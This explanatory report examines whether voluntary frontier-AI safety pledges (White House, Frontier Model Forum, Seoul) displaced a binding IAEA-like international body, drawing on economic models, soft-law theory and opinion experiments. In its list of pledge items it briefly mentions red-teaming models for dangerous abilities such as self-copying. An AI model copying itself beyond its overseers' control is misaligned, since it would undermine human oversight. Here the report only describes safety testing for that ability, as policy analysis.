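# Did voluntary AI company commitments take the place of binding international institutions?

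## The pledges, the proposed institutions and the claim that one displaced the other

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise about its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the leading AI developers made several pledges, mostly at the invitation of the US, British and South Korean governments. The pledges concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and deal mainly with safety testing, security and disclosure.

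In the same period, some company leaders and officials were asking for a binding international institution, meaning a treaty, or a body created by one, whose rules member states must follow by law. Their usual model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By December 2026 governments had created no such agency for AI. One explanation, the substitution claim, is that the pledges absorbed the political demand for it. Political demand here means how much voters, campaigners, experts or officials want a rule or body and the effort they put into getting it. Others think that the pledges brought binding rules closer, or that no treaty was ever within reach.

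### The proposed agency

The main proposal of 2023 was OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post of 22 May by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief executive, president and chief scientist. It discusses future AI far beyond human-level general intelligence. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They called for safety research and for coordination among the leading projects, perhaps through a joint government project or an agreed yearly limit on the growth of capabilities. They also wrote that the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA".

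Under this scheme, any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. The authority could send inspectors, order audits, check systems against safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed a model and set security requirements. Altman and his colleagues hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable.

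They then laid out two steps. Companies would first agree voluntarily to "begin implementing elements of what such an agency might one day require", and individual countries would later put the same requirements into effect. The post does not give a date or a trigger for moving from one step to the next, or explain how national rules would lead to an international agency.

OpenAI also proposed that companies and open-source projects working below the threshold should face no licences or audits of this kind. In its post, it judged the risks of 2023 systems comparable to those of other Internet technologies and proposed the agency for later systems. The agency's absence in 2023 or 2024 is therefore weak evidence that anything displaced it, because OpenAI, its best-known corporate sponsor, had not asked for it to exist by then.

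Three weeks later, at a press briefing on online disinformation on 12 June, Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres whether the UN should bring governments together on AI. According to the UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres replied that he would be favourable to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He admired the IAEA's expertise and its regulatory functions, which he described as limited. When Lederer pressed him for detail, he said that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

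At the same briefing, Guterres called for a constant process of "soft law", meaning codes of conduct and similar texts without legal force. He said that when technology moves quickly, norms that governments fix today will probably be out of date tomorrow. He also said that AI developers were the first to call for regulation, though "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the agency idea and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*.

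On 18 July, three days before seven companies made their pledges at the White House, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and makes no rules. So even officials who wanted a new body were partly asking for one that would not have bound anyone. Guterres promised an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

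### The three pledges

| Date | Event | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI proposes an IAEA-like authority | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever |
| 12 June 2023 | UN Secretary-General favours an AI agency | Guterres |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 26 July 2023 | Launch of the Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (Amazon and Meta joined later) |
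| 12 September 2023 | Second round of the White House commitments | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple joins the White House commitments, making 16 companies | Apple |
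| 7 February 2025 | Four more companies join the Seoul commitments, making 20 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

**The White House commitments.** The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies promised to:

1. test their models with internal and external "red teams", people who attack a model to find its weaknesses and dangerous abilities, including any ability to help build biological weapons or to copy itself;
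2. share information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum that they would set up or join;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
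7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last item added little to what the companies were already advertising. The other items had more substance, but much of it depended on the surrounding clauses.

Under one of those clauses, the companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This appears to make the pledge a placeholder for law, which counts against the view that its purpose was to keep law away. But the clause has no expiry date, does not require the companies to support the regulation that would replace the pledge, and does not specify whether that regulation would be national or international.

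A second clause limits promises about particular models to models more powerful than any already released, and lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the released models. The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Under the first-round wording from July, a firm such as Salesforce might never have released a model that these promises covered.

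President Joe Biden's administration was open about the limits of the commitments. Its preamble to the July text calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and promises to pursue legislation at home. Its international aim is weaker, a "strong international code of conduct". The accompanying fact sheet, held in the policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists 20 governments that Washington had consulted and mentions discussions at the UN. Neither document mentions a treaty or an agency. In September the White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action", by which it again meant domestic measures, namely an executive order and legislation. When Apple signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*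 (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", which suggests more permanence than "first step".

VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* pointed out at the time that nobody could enforce the commitments as such. However, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deception. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warned that signatories might expose themselves to such action. The offence would be misleading the public, so a company that had promised nothing could release an untested model without that risk.

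**The Frontier Model Forum.** Five days after the White House meeting, four of the seven companies announced the kind of forum that the second commitment required. The Forum is an organisation rather than a pledge, but its members use it to carry out that commitment. In their joint launch statement (Anthropic, 2023), the founders said the Forum aimed to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support beneficial uses of AI. They also wanted to support existing government processes, and named the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the work of the OECD and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. They did not name the UN or an agency like the one OpenAI had proposed two months earlier.

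According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and business leagues. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. It does not lobby, though its members may do so in their own names. Its published mandates cover best practices, research and information exchange, but include no power to inspect or penalise members. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum required them to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of putting safeguards into them.

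The Seoul commitments of May 2024 go furthest. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to a meeting at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains which safeguards will keep the model below them, and decides in advance what to do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

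That last promise resembles a power that OpenAI wanted to give an international authority. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether it has crossed them. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. The text has no equivalent of the White House duration clause, so the pledge does not lapse when regulation arrives. Its one link to international law is that thresholds should be consistent with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If states ever concluded a treaty on dangerous AI capabilities, the companies would already have agreed to take account of it.

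Pledges differ in breadth (the share of an industry that joins) and depth (how much they demand). The Seoul commitments were deeper than the White House ones and had signatories from more countries, including China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined in February 2025, raising the number of Chinese signatories from one to three (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose free chatbot had just caused Nvidia's share price to fall, was not among them.

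### Four parts of the substitution claim

The worry that pledges might displace law arose soon after the pledges themselves. *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, published in autumn 2023 by the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil, was mainly about responsible scaling policies, early safety frameworks of which Anthropic had just published one. Wasil (2023) did not object in principle to companies making promises, but argued that the promises should not be a reason to keep governments out, and that "we should not let them distract us from what we need", which was binding regulation. Wasil also gave a reason to expect the promises to fail. A company that needs two years to make a system safe, and believes its rival is two months behind, will feel pressure to go ahead anyway. Wasil was warning about what might happen, and showing that it did happen requires four separate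 findings.

1. *Demand for an institution existed.* OpenAI, Guterres, Sunak and some UN member states had all spoken in favour by July 2023. Wasil could also list a proposed worldwide cap on the computing power used for AI development and a treaty that a group of forecasters had drafted. All this establishes the wish. How much effort anyone put behind it is harder to tell, and the effort is what a pledge could have absorbed.
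2. *The pledges lowered or diverted that demand.* People may have concluded that the problem was in hand. Officials may have spent on codes and summits the time that they would have spent on a treaty. In either case demand must have changed after July 2023, and the pledges must have caused the change, when ordinary loss of public interest could have done the same.
3. *An institution would otherwise have been more likely.* Demand can fall without any effect on the outcome, if the outcome was already impossible. This part concerns a world in which companies made no pledges, so the evidence for it can only be indirect.
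4. *The companies gained from this and sought it.* Gain and intention can come apart. A company may profit from the absence of a treaty that it sincerely wanted, or may work to prevent one that was never coming.

The first three parts of the claim together describe forestalling, which is self-regulation that makes a law or treaty less likely. The fourth part concerns who benefited and who intended to. It could be entirely true even if the third is false, so even a damning lobbying record does not show that a treaty would otherwise have been agreed.

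The substitution claim is that the pledges made a binding international institution less likely to exist by a given date than if companies had made none. The stepping-stone claim is that they made one more likely. The no-effect claim is that the probability is the same, and close to zero, with or without the pledges. Which claim is correct can depend on the date chosen. For example, pledges could delay a treaty by five years but make it more likely within twenty, in which case the substitution claim would hold for the earlier date and the stepping-stone claim for the later one.

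### The stepping-stone claim

The most developed version of the argument that voluntary pledges can lead to law comes from Peter Wildeford, who attended the Paris summit in February 2025 as companies published their safety frameworks. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a sequence in which individual companies adopt internal policies, then governments and industry turn these into shared goals, as at the White House and in Seoul. Companies learn which practices work, and those become best practice. If some companies ignore best practice, or if it proves inadequate, legislators write it into law and can add requirements that no company volunteered. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, since airlines adopted technical standards through their associations before the Federal Aviation Administration made such standards compulsory. On this view, early pledges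 make good laws possible, because legislators who move first have no evidence about which rules will work. Courts may also act before legislators do. When they decide whether a company was negligent, they look at what similar companies normally do, so a common promise can become a legal standard of care.

Wildeford also saw that companies can withdraw whenever they like, that competition rewards those that cut corners, and that aviation had decades for a process that AI may have to complete in a few years. A further difficulty for this report's question is that the aviation sequence ends with a national regulator, and a company can complete every step without any state signing a treaty.

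Several people made the same argument on the day of the Seoul announcement, in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, one of the signatories, said that the agreement "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, called it an important step towards "an international governance regime", but insisted that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. These statements are predictions, and praise is expected in a government press release, but they show that respected supporters of regulation saw no conflict between the pledges and binding rules.

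At first sight, OpenAI's conduct in 2026 appears to follow the sequence planned in 2023. In June, OpenAI urged the federal government to build a national framework on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and in September it called for binding national rules. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described the September call as a reversal, although national rules were the second step in the 2023 post.

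Calls for an international body have also returned. In May a senior OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, said that the company would support a global body led by the US with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Altman proposed a US-led forum in July. It would set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies access to the technology if they take part and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Such a forum would offer benefits to those who join, unlike an inspectorate to which every large project must submit. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported a further appeal for American leadership on 21 September. Two days later Altman asked the Security Council for global standards,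 according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

The order of events fits the stepping-stone claim, but the earlier pledges may not have caused the September call for rules. Euronews noted that the call came a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date, which it had delayed over cybersecurity concerns. A company that has just built something it considers dangerous may want rules regardless of what it promised three years earlier.

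### The no-effect claim

The strongest version of the no-effect claim starts from Guterres's remark that only member states can create an agency. In 2023 the state that mattered most was the United States, home to all seven of the first signatories, and it was not seeking one. Its government wanted an international code of conduct, and a treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate when even ordinary AI legislation had poor prospects. Guterres told the Security Council about other obstacles: powerful models were already publicly available, AI tools can cross borders almost without trace, unlike nuclear material, and private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. If all this is right, there would have been no binding international institution even without the pledges.

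Bender, a critic whom Tech Brew (2023) interviewed in the week of the White House announcement, came close to this position. Bender thought the administration might have felt "stymied by the split Congress" and wanted to look active. Bender also expected little from pledges with "no teeth". The argument was about national regulation, but it applies more strongly to a treaty, which is harder to pass.

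What governments consider politically feasible depends partly on how hard people press them, but the claim that the pledges had no effect treats feasibility as fixed. A pledge that eased the pressure in 2023 could have made a treaty less feasible in 2025. Supporting the claim for the whole period would require evidence that governments would have refused a binding body even under much stronger pressure.

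## Economic theory on why firms pledge before governments act

Economists have modelled how companies can ease political pressure by restraining themselves. The standard account is *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), which is about pollution. It assumes that citizens who want a law must spend time and money to get it. They must find one another, raise funds, learn the subject and lobby against an industry that already has lobbyists. If the law would not benefit them enough to justify the time and money, they will not begin.

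### Restraint under the threat of a law

In the model, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then see the result and decide whether to organise. If they do, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a rule; otherwise, the voluntary restraint stands.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a law would be worth 60 to citizens and organising to get it would cost them 40. If companies do nothing, citizens organise and end up with 20. If companies first adopt safeguards worth 15, and a law on top of those would bring the total to 63, organising still gains citizens 48 for a cost of 40, so they go ahead. If the safeguards are worth 25 and a law would bring the total to 65, organising gains citizens 40, exactly what it costs, so they don't organise. The companies therefore have no reason to offer more than 25.

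Citizens are also better off, with 25 instead of 20. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies deter citizens from organising by improving what citizens would have even if they did organise, whereas in ordinary business competition a company keeps a rival out by making entry less rewarding. Lyon later explained the argument for general readers in *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), adding that citizens keep their unspent political resources and can use them later if the industry's efforts fall short. So even proof that the AI pledges forestalled a treaty would not show that they did harm.

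This favourable result depends on several assumptions, and AI pledges fit most of them poorly. The restraint has to be real. A factory that has installed filters has cut its emissions, but a company that has promised to publish a safety framework may write a weak one. Citizens have to know roughly what the restraint is worth. They must also be able to organise later about as easily as now, which they cannot do if the public has lost interest or if the harm is sudden and irreversible. The people who might organise also have to represent everyone at risk. American campaigners could settle for safeguards that satisfy Americans, while a treaty would also have protected people elsewhere.

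Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases as the threat grew. This supports the idea that companies respond to political pressure, but it does not show that the cuts prevented any laws.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, 2017) uses a single game to model how companies, activists and a regulator interact over time. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts companies. With an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to forestall regulation, which helps companies and hurts activists. Self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also causes delay, which is relevant to the claim that voluntary commitments took the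 place of binding institutions. No international AI regulator existed in 2023, so under this model the threat that led companies to restrain themselves would have come from national governments or public campaigns.

### Programmes that governments sponsor

The companies in the 2000 model act on their own initiative, whereas the AI companies made most of their pledges at a government's invitation. According to Lyon's article in *Regulation*, industry codes tend to appear when the threat of regulation is strong, but the US government tends to set up voluntary programmes when there is no such threat, because officials who cannot pass a law still want to do something.

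*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) presents a model in which voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when opposition has made a tax infeasible. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a cheap and superior way to forestall clumsy regulation. Lyon's example is climate policy in 1993. President Bill Clinton's administration floated taxes on carbon and on energy but gave up by June after fierce resistance. Later that year it published a plan made up of subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon's account is close to an economist's version of the no-effect claim, since the voluntary programme exists because the binding measure has already failed.

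However, Lyon also thought such programmes could do damage. If an industry expects a mild, helpful programme to follow the defeat of a bill, it has more reason to spend money on defeating the bill. The prospect of the programme therefore lowers the chance of a law before anyone has signed up. For this to have happened with AI, companies would have to have expected something like the White House invitation while they were still deciding how hard to resist stronger proposals. Evidence for it would come from their lobbying before July 2023, not from a later fall in public concern.

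### Regulators who learn from the companies

Companies also know much more about AI than governments do. McCarty (2017), in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, modelled a similar gap in knowledge. In his model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a company. The company holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the company's efforts to regulate itself.

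McCarty's main result is that regulation moves closer to what the company wants as the subject becomes more complex. The model allows for the stepping-stone sequence that Wildeford described, but the resulting law would lean towards the companies because legislators would be choosing from what companies had decided to develop and reveal.

McCarty also found that a company invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use that work against it. For example, a company that spends heavily on measuring dangerous capabilities gives a hostile regulator the means to set strict limits. An international agency that answered to many governments would probably share fewer of a US company's aims than a US agency would. If so, a serious prospect of an international agency could have made the pledges shallower. McCarty assumes that governments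 have no independent source of knowledge, so how far this applies to AI depends on whether they can test models themselves.

### When a pledge pays

The forestalling argument reduces to a simple condition. A pledge pays for a company if

(p − q) × L > k

where p is the chance of a binding rule without the pledge, q is the chance with it, L is what the rule would cost the company, and k is what the pledge costs. The left side is the expected loss that the pledge avoids. The figures below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

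| Rule | p | q | L | (p − q) × L | k | Does the pledge pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | 0.40 | 0.25 | 100 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Treaty as costly as the law | 0.03 | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Treaty ten times as costly | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | Yes |

A company that feared only the cheaper treaty would not pledge. But one pledge can affect both rules, and the company pays for it only once. If the company faces both the domestic law and the cheaper treaty, the pledge avoids an expected loss of 16, of which 15 comes from the law. The company would make the same pledge if nobody had ever proposed a treaty, but the pledge still cuts the chance of a treaty by a third, from 3% to 2%. Companies may therefore forestall a treaty as a by-product of forestalling domestic law, so the lack of any plan to stop a treaty is weak evidence that the pledges did not make one less likely.

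The last row of the table is a reason not to read too much into the by-product argument. A treaty that capped the computing power available for AI, or let inspectors block the release of a model, could cost a leading developer far more than an ordinary domestic law, so the developer might think even a 3% chance of such a treaty worth reducing. Whether companies had a motive to forestall a treaty therefore depends on how strict a treaty they imagined. The proposals made in 2023 ranged from an inspectorate to a panel that would only assess research.

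The condition also treats the industry as one company. Suppose the domestic figures describe a joint pledge by seven companies, and that if one stayed out, the chance of a law would be 0.27 instead of 0.25. That company would lose 2 from the higher chance of a law but save 5 by not pledging. If all seven reasoned this way, the pledge would collapse, so something else has to hold it together, such as the embarrassment of refusing a president. Wide participation may also matter in its own right. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, reports experiments in which voluntary programmes weakened support for regulation most when every company in an industry joined.

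Some companies want the rule. For them L is negative, and a pledge can benefit them by making the rule more likely. Lyon's example is DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. It was well ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes. The offer was a sign to governments that a phase-out was affordable, and in 1990 they tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, to end production by 2000. Suppose a treaty would be worth 50 to a company (L = −50) and a pledge raises the chance of one from 0.03 to 0.15. The pledge then brings an expected gain of 6 for a cost of 5.

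Lyon drew an important distinction between an industry acting together to protect itself and a single company seeking an advantage over its rivals. The White House and Seoul commitments fit the first motive better because they were joint promises. A company's own safety framework could serve either purpose. A developer ahead of its competitors on safety might want its framework to become law, and would gain most if foreign competitors had to follow the same rules.

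### Soft law as a substitute and as a route

Legal scholars have also asked why governments often choose non-binding declarations and codes over treaties. In *International Organization* in 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated the hardness of law as a matter of degree. An agreement is hard if it binds its parties, states their duties precisely and gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. A treaty creating the IAEA-like authority that OpenAI proposed would have had all three features. The Seoul commitments, under which companies set and police their own thresholds, are soft in all three respects. They are also promises by companies, so a theory about states applies to them only by analogy.

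According to the arguments reviewed in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), states tend to prefer hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and damaging, and soft law when many parties are involved, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home would be difficult or the subject is politically sensitive. Frontier AI in 2023 met both descriptions, because a company could gain a great deal by skipping safety tests, but nobody knew which tests would be needed in three years. The theory explains why governments might begin with soft law without implying that they would stop there.

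Abbott and Snidal thought that states sometimes design soft law as "a way station to harder legalization" but that it is often "preferable on its own terms". In later work they described three routes to stronger cooperation. States can sign a general treaty and add detail later, start a treaty among a few countries and then admit more, or begin with a non-binding text and make it binding. The AI pledges could at most be the start of the third route, and a government would still have to take up the text and propose it to other governments. Other scholars whom Shaffer and Pollack discuss put more weight on learning. They think governments that compare practices and review one another's work come to trust each other and may change what they want.

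Shaffer and Pollack added that soft and hard law can also work against each other. They warned against treating legal texts as actors and asked who promotes a text and why. Where powerful states agree, they expect soft law to develop into hard law or fill in its details. Where powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs, they expect governments to use one kind of law to undermine the other, as the United States and the European Union did in their dispute over genetically modified food. Most of their cases involve challenges to existing rules, so they apply only loosely to an AI agency that nobody had created. Their distinction between agreement and disagreement is still useful, because if the United States, China and the European Union disagreed about who may build powerful AI, a company pledge would have had little chance of growing into a treaty, and inspections would not have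 removed that disagreement.

### Voluntary agreements in a race to build AI

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applied game theory to safety promises between AI developers two years before the White House commitments. In its model, two companies race through about 100 development steps for a large prize. At each step, a company can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move s times as fast. A winner that skipped precautions has a probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

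Two careful companies do better than two careless ones when s × (1 − r) is below 1, because the extra speed no longer makes up for the risk. But a careless company racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so caution spreads by itself only when the risk is much higher, with 3s × (1 − r) below 1. With s = 1.5, the value Han and colleagues mainly used, the two thresholds are risks of about 33% and 78%. Between those thresholds, companies would be better off if all took precautions, but each has an incentive to skip them. Below 33%, companies do better as a group if they skip precautions.

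A regulator who punished all risk-taking would help in the middle range but would suppress worthwhile risks in the low range. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore let companies choose whether to sign a safety agreement before the race, which takes effect only if both sign. If a company signs and then skips precautions, either the other company or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A company that refuses to sign faces no penalty. In their simulations, companies then copied whichever strategies earned the most.

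The agreements worked well. At low risk, most companies declined to sign and openly went without precautions. In much of the middle range, the most common type of company signed, kept its word and punished those that did not, and unsafe conduct became rarer than with punishment alone. At high risk, companies took precautions without any agreement. The results were weaker when punishment was inefficient. When it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some companies survived by signing and then breaking their promise.

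The real pledges lack two features of the model's agreements, a penalty and reciprocity. The White House and Seoul texts contain no penalty, and action by the Federal Trade Commission over a misleading promise would not slow a company's research. In the model, companies that sign take precautions only when their rival has signed too, so refusing to sign brings no head start. The real pledges do not depend on what rivals do, so a developer that stays out can gain from the caution of those that joined.

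Han and colleagues suggest that the penalty could be damage to a company's public reputation, or could come from an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations. When an institution imposes the penalty, the voluntary agreement and the international institution depend on each other, so the model is a poor argument for replacing an agency with pledges.

The model also leaves out the public. In a disaster, the careless company loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed, so the range in which risk-taking is "collectively" best is based only on the companies' interests. If a failure could injure millions of outsiders, that range would shrink, and the case against punishing companies that never signed would weaken.

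### Where theory runs out

None of these models gives real values for p and q, and nobody can observe p, because the companies did pledge. A pledge also does not reveal why a company made it. Companies could have signed the same text because they wanted to forestall a law, because they wanted a law for their rivals, or because a president invited them and no law was coming.

Other evidence can help distinguish between these possibilities. If companies were forestalling regulation, people who learn of a pledge should want regulation less, and the companies should resist binding rules when legislators propose them. If a company wanted the rule, it should support it even when the details are inconvenient. If no law was coming, officials should have given up on one before they invited the companies to make pledges.

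The effect of pledges on treaties is harder to test than their effect on national laws. The models of self-regulation have a single legislature or regulator, which citizens can pressure. A treaty needs several governments to agree, and campaigners in one country have little influence over the others. A pledge could therefore greatly reduce American demand for a treaty but barely change its chances, if China would have refused to sign. It could also have a large effect if the United States was the only government blocking the treaty.

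## Experiments on whether company pledges weaken support for regulation

Researchers say a pledge "crowds out" support for regulation if it makes people want less regulation, and "crowds in" support if it makes them want more. Since 2013, several teams have tested for both effects by telling people about companies' voluntary efforts and then asking what the government should do. Almost all of this work concerns the environment, and its results conflict.

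### Pledges by a whole industry or half of it

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports the largest set of experiments. Between 2013 and 2016, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz surveyed American voters, environmental activists and government officials about six possible regulations. Five were bans on bluefin tuna, genetically modified food, neonicotinoid insecticides (which may kill bees), plastic food and drink containers, and wind turbines in places where they endanger birds. The sixth would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

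Respondents first read short arguments for and against a regulation and gave their opinion, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. They then read about a pledge that either all or half of the companies in the industry had joined, and answered again. The pledge was also either deep or shallow. For example, makers of plastic containers promised 70% or 30% recycled content, and tuna companies promised to stay out of 40% or 20% of the waters where bluefin live. Finally, respondents considered the same promise with the other level of participation.

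The table shows how many points support for regulation fell between the baseline answer and the answer about the first pledge. The figures come from the supplement to *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*

| Group | Respondents | All firms, deep | All firms, shallow | Half of firms, deep | Half of firms, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
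| Signatories of a climate petition | 1,722 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Government officials (2015) | 923 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The voters, a sample of 1,708 adults, also responded more to pledges by a whole industry. Unlike the activists, they reacted in much the same way to deep and shallow pledges.

In 2016 the researchers asked another 608 officials about pledges with five levels of participation. Support for regulation fell by 14 points when every company joined, by 8 when 95% joined, by 4 when 75% joined, and by 2 to 4 when about half joined. Raising participation from 95% to 100% therefore lowered support about as much as raising it from 55% to 95%.

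In a summary for general readers, Malhotra (2019) also reported simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without a pledge, 16% with a broad but shallow pledge and 4% with a broad and deep one. These differences are much larger than the changes in opinion, probably because a drop of 10 or 20 points in support turns many narrow majorities into minorities. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", where greenwashing means making weak environmental efforts look impressive. The percentages depend on the simulation's rules about who wins, so they don't reliably show how often a real legislature would drop a bill.

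The wording of the questions probably made the pledges look better. Respondents had to suppose that companies "take these steps without being required by the government", so they were judging a world where companies kept their promises. People who read about the White House commitments had no assurance that companies would keep them.

Asking everyone for a baseline opinion could also have distorted the answers. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in 2018 with two more experiments, each with about 2,000 people, in which some respondents gave no baseline opinion. The results were about the same. Seeing several pledges in a row seems to have affected the answers more. When the researchers counted only the first pledge on the first issue, which respondents couldn't compare with an earlier one, a half-industry pledge cut support by 4 points among officials and by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters.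 A whole-industry pledge cut officials' support by 9 points. Outside a survey, most people hear about one pledge at a time, so a pledge's breadth may matter somewhat less than the main results suggest.

### A replication that found almost nothing

Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, expected pledges to have little overall effect on public opinion. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a common label for voluntary corporate standards.) They ran two studies with over 2,800 people, chosen to represent the US population, and registered their methods in advance. They used real company efforts rather than invented pledges, along with laws that legislators had passed or proposed.

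In the first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. Separately, some were told that the company supported a bill requiring deposits on bottles, some were told that it opposed the bill, and the rest were told nothing about its position. Coca-Cola had taken both positions in different places, so neither statement was false. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill and did not make the company better at persuading people for or against it. This counts against the idea that companies use pledges to earn goodwill and then use that goodwill to persuade the public to oppose a law.

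Kim and colleagues designed their second study to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have fixed views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's bee-protection efforts, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth endorsed. Their support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher than that of people who had not read about Walmart, and about 5 points higher than before they read about it. The researchers considered the 3-point difference, about one-seventh of a standard deviation, too small to matter in practice.

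This small rise may be the net result of two larger, opposing effects. People who read about Walmart were more likely to believe that companies were already fixing the problem, and those who believed this supported regulation less. People who read about Walmart were also less likely to expect it to oppose new rules, which makes regulation look more feasible, and those who expected no opposition supported regulation more. Kim and colleagues randomly chose who read about Walmart, but they could not randomly assign these beliefs, so the links between the beliefs and support for regulation are only correlations.

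Both mechanisms could apply to AI. When a president announces safety promises from seven leading companies, people may conclude that someone is dealing with the problem. But several of those companies' leaders had also asked for regulation, which gave the public unusually good reason to think the industry would accept it.

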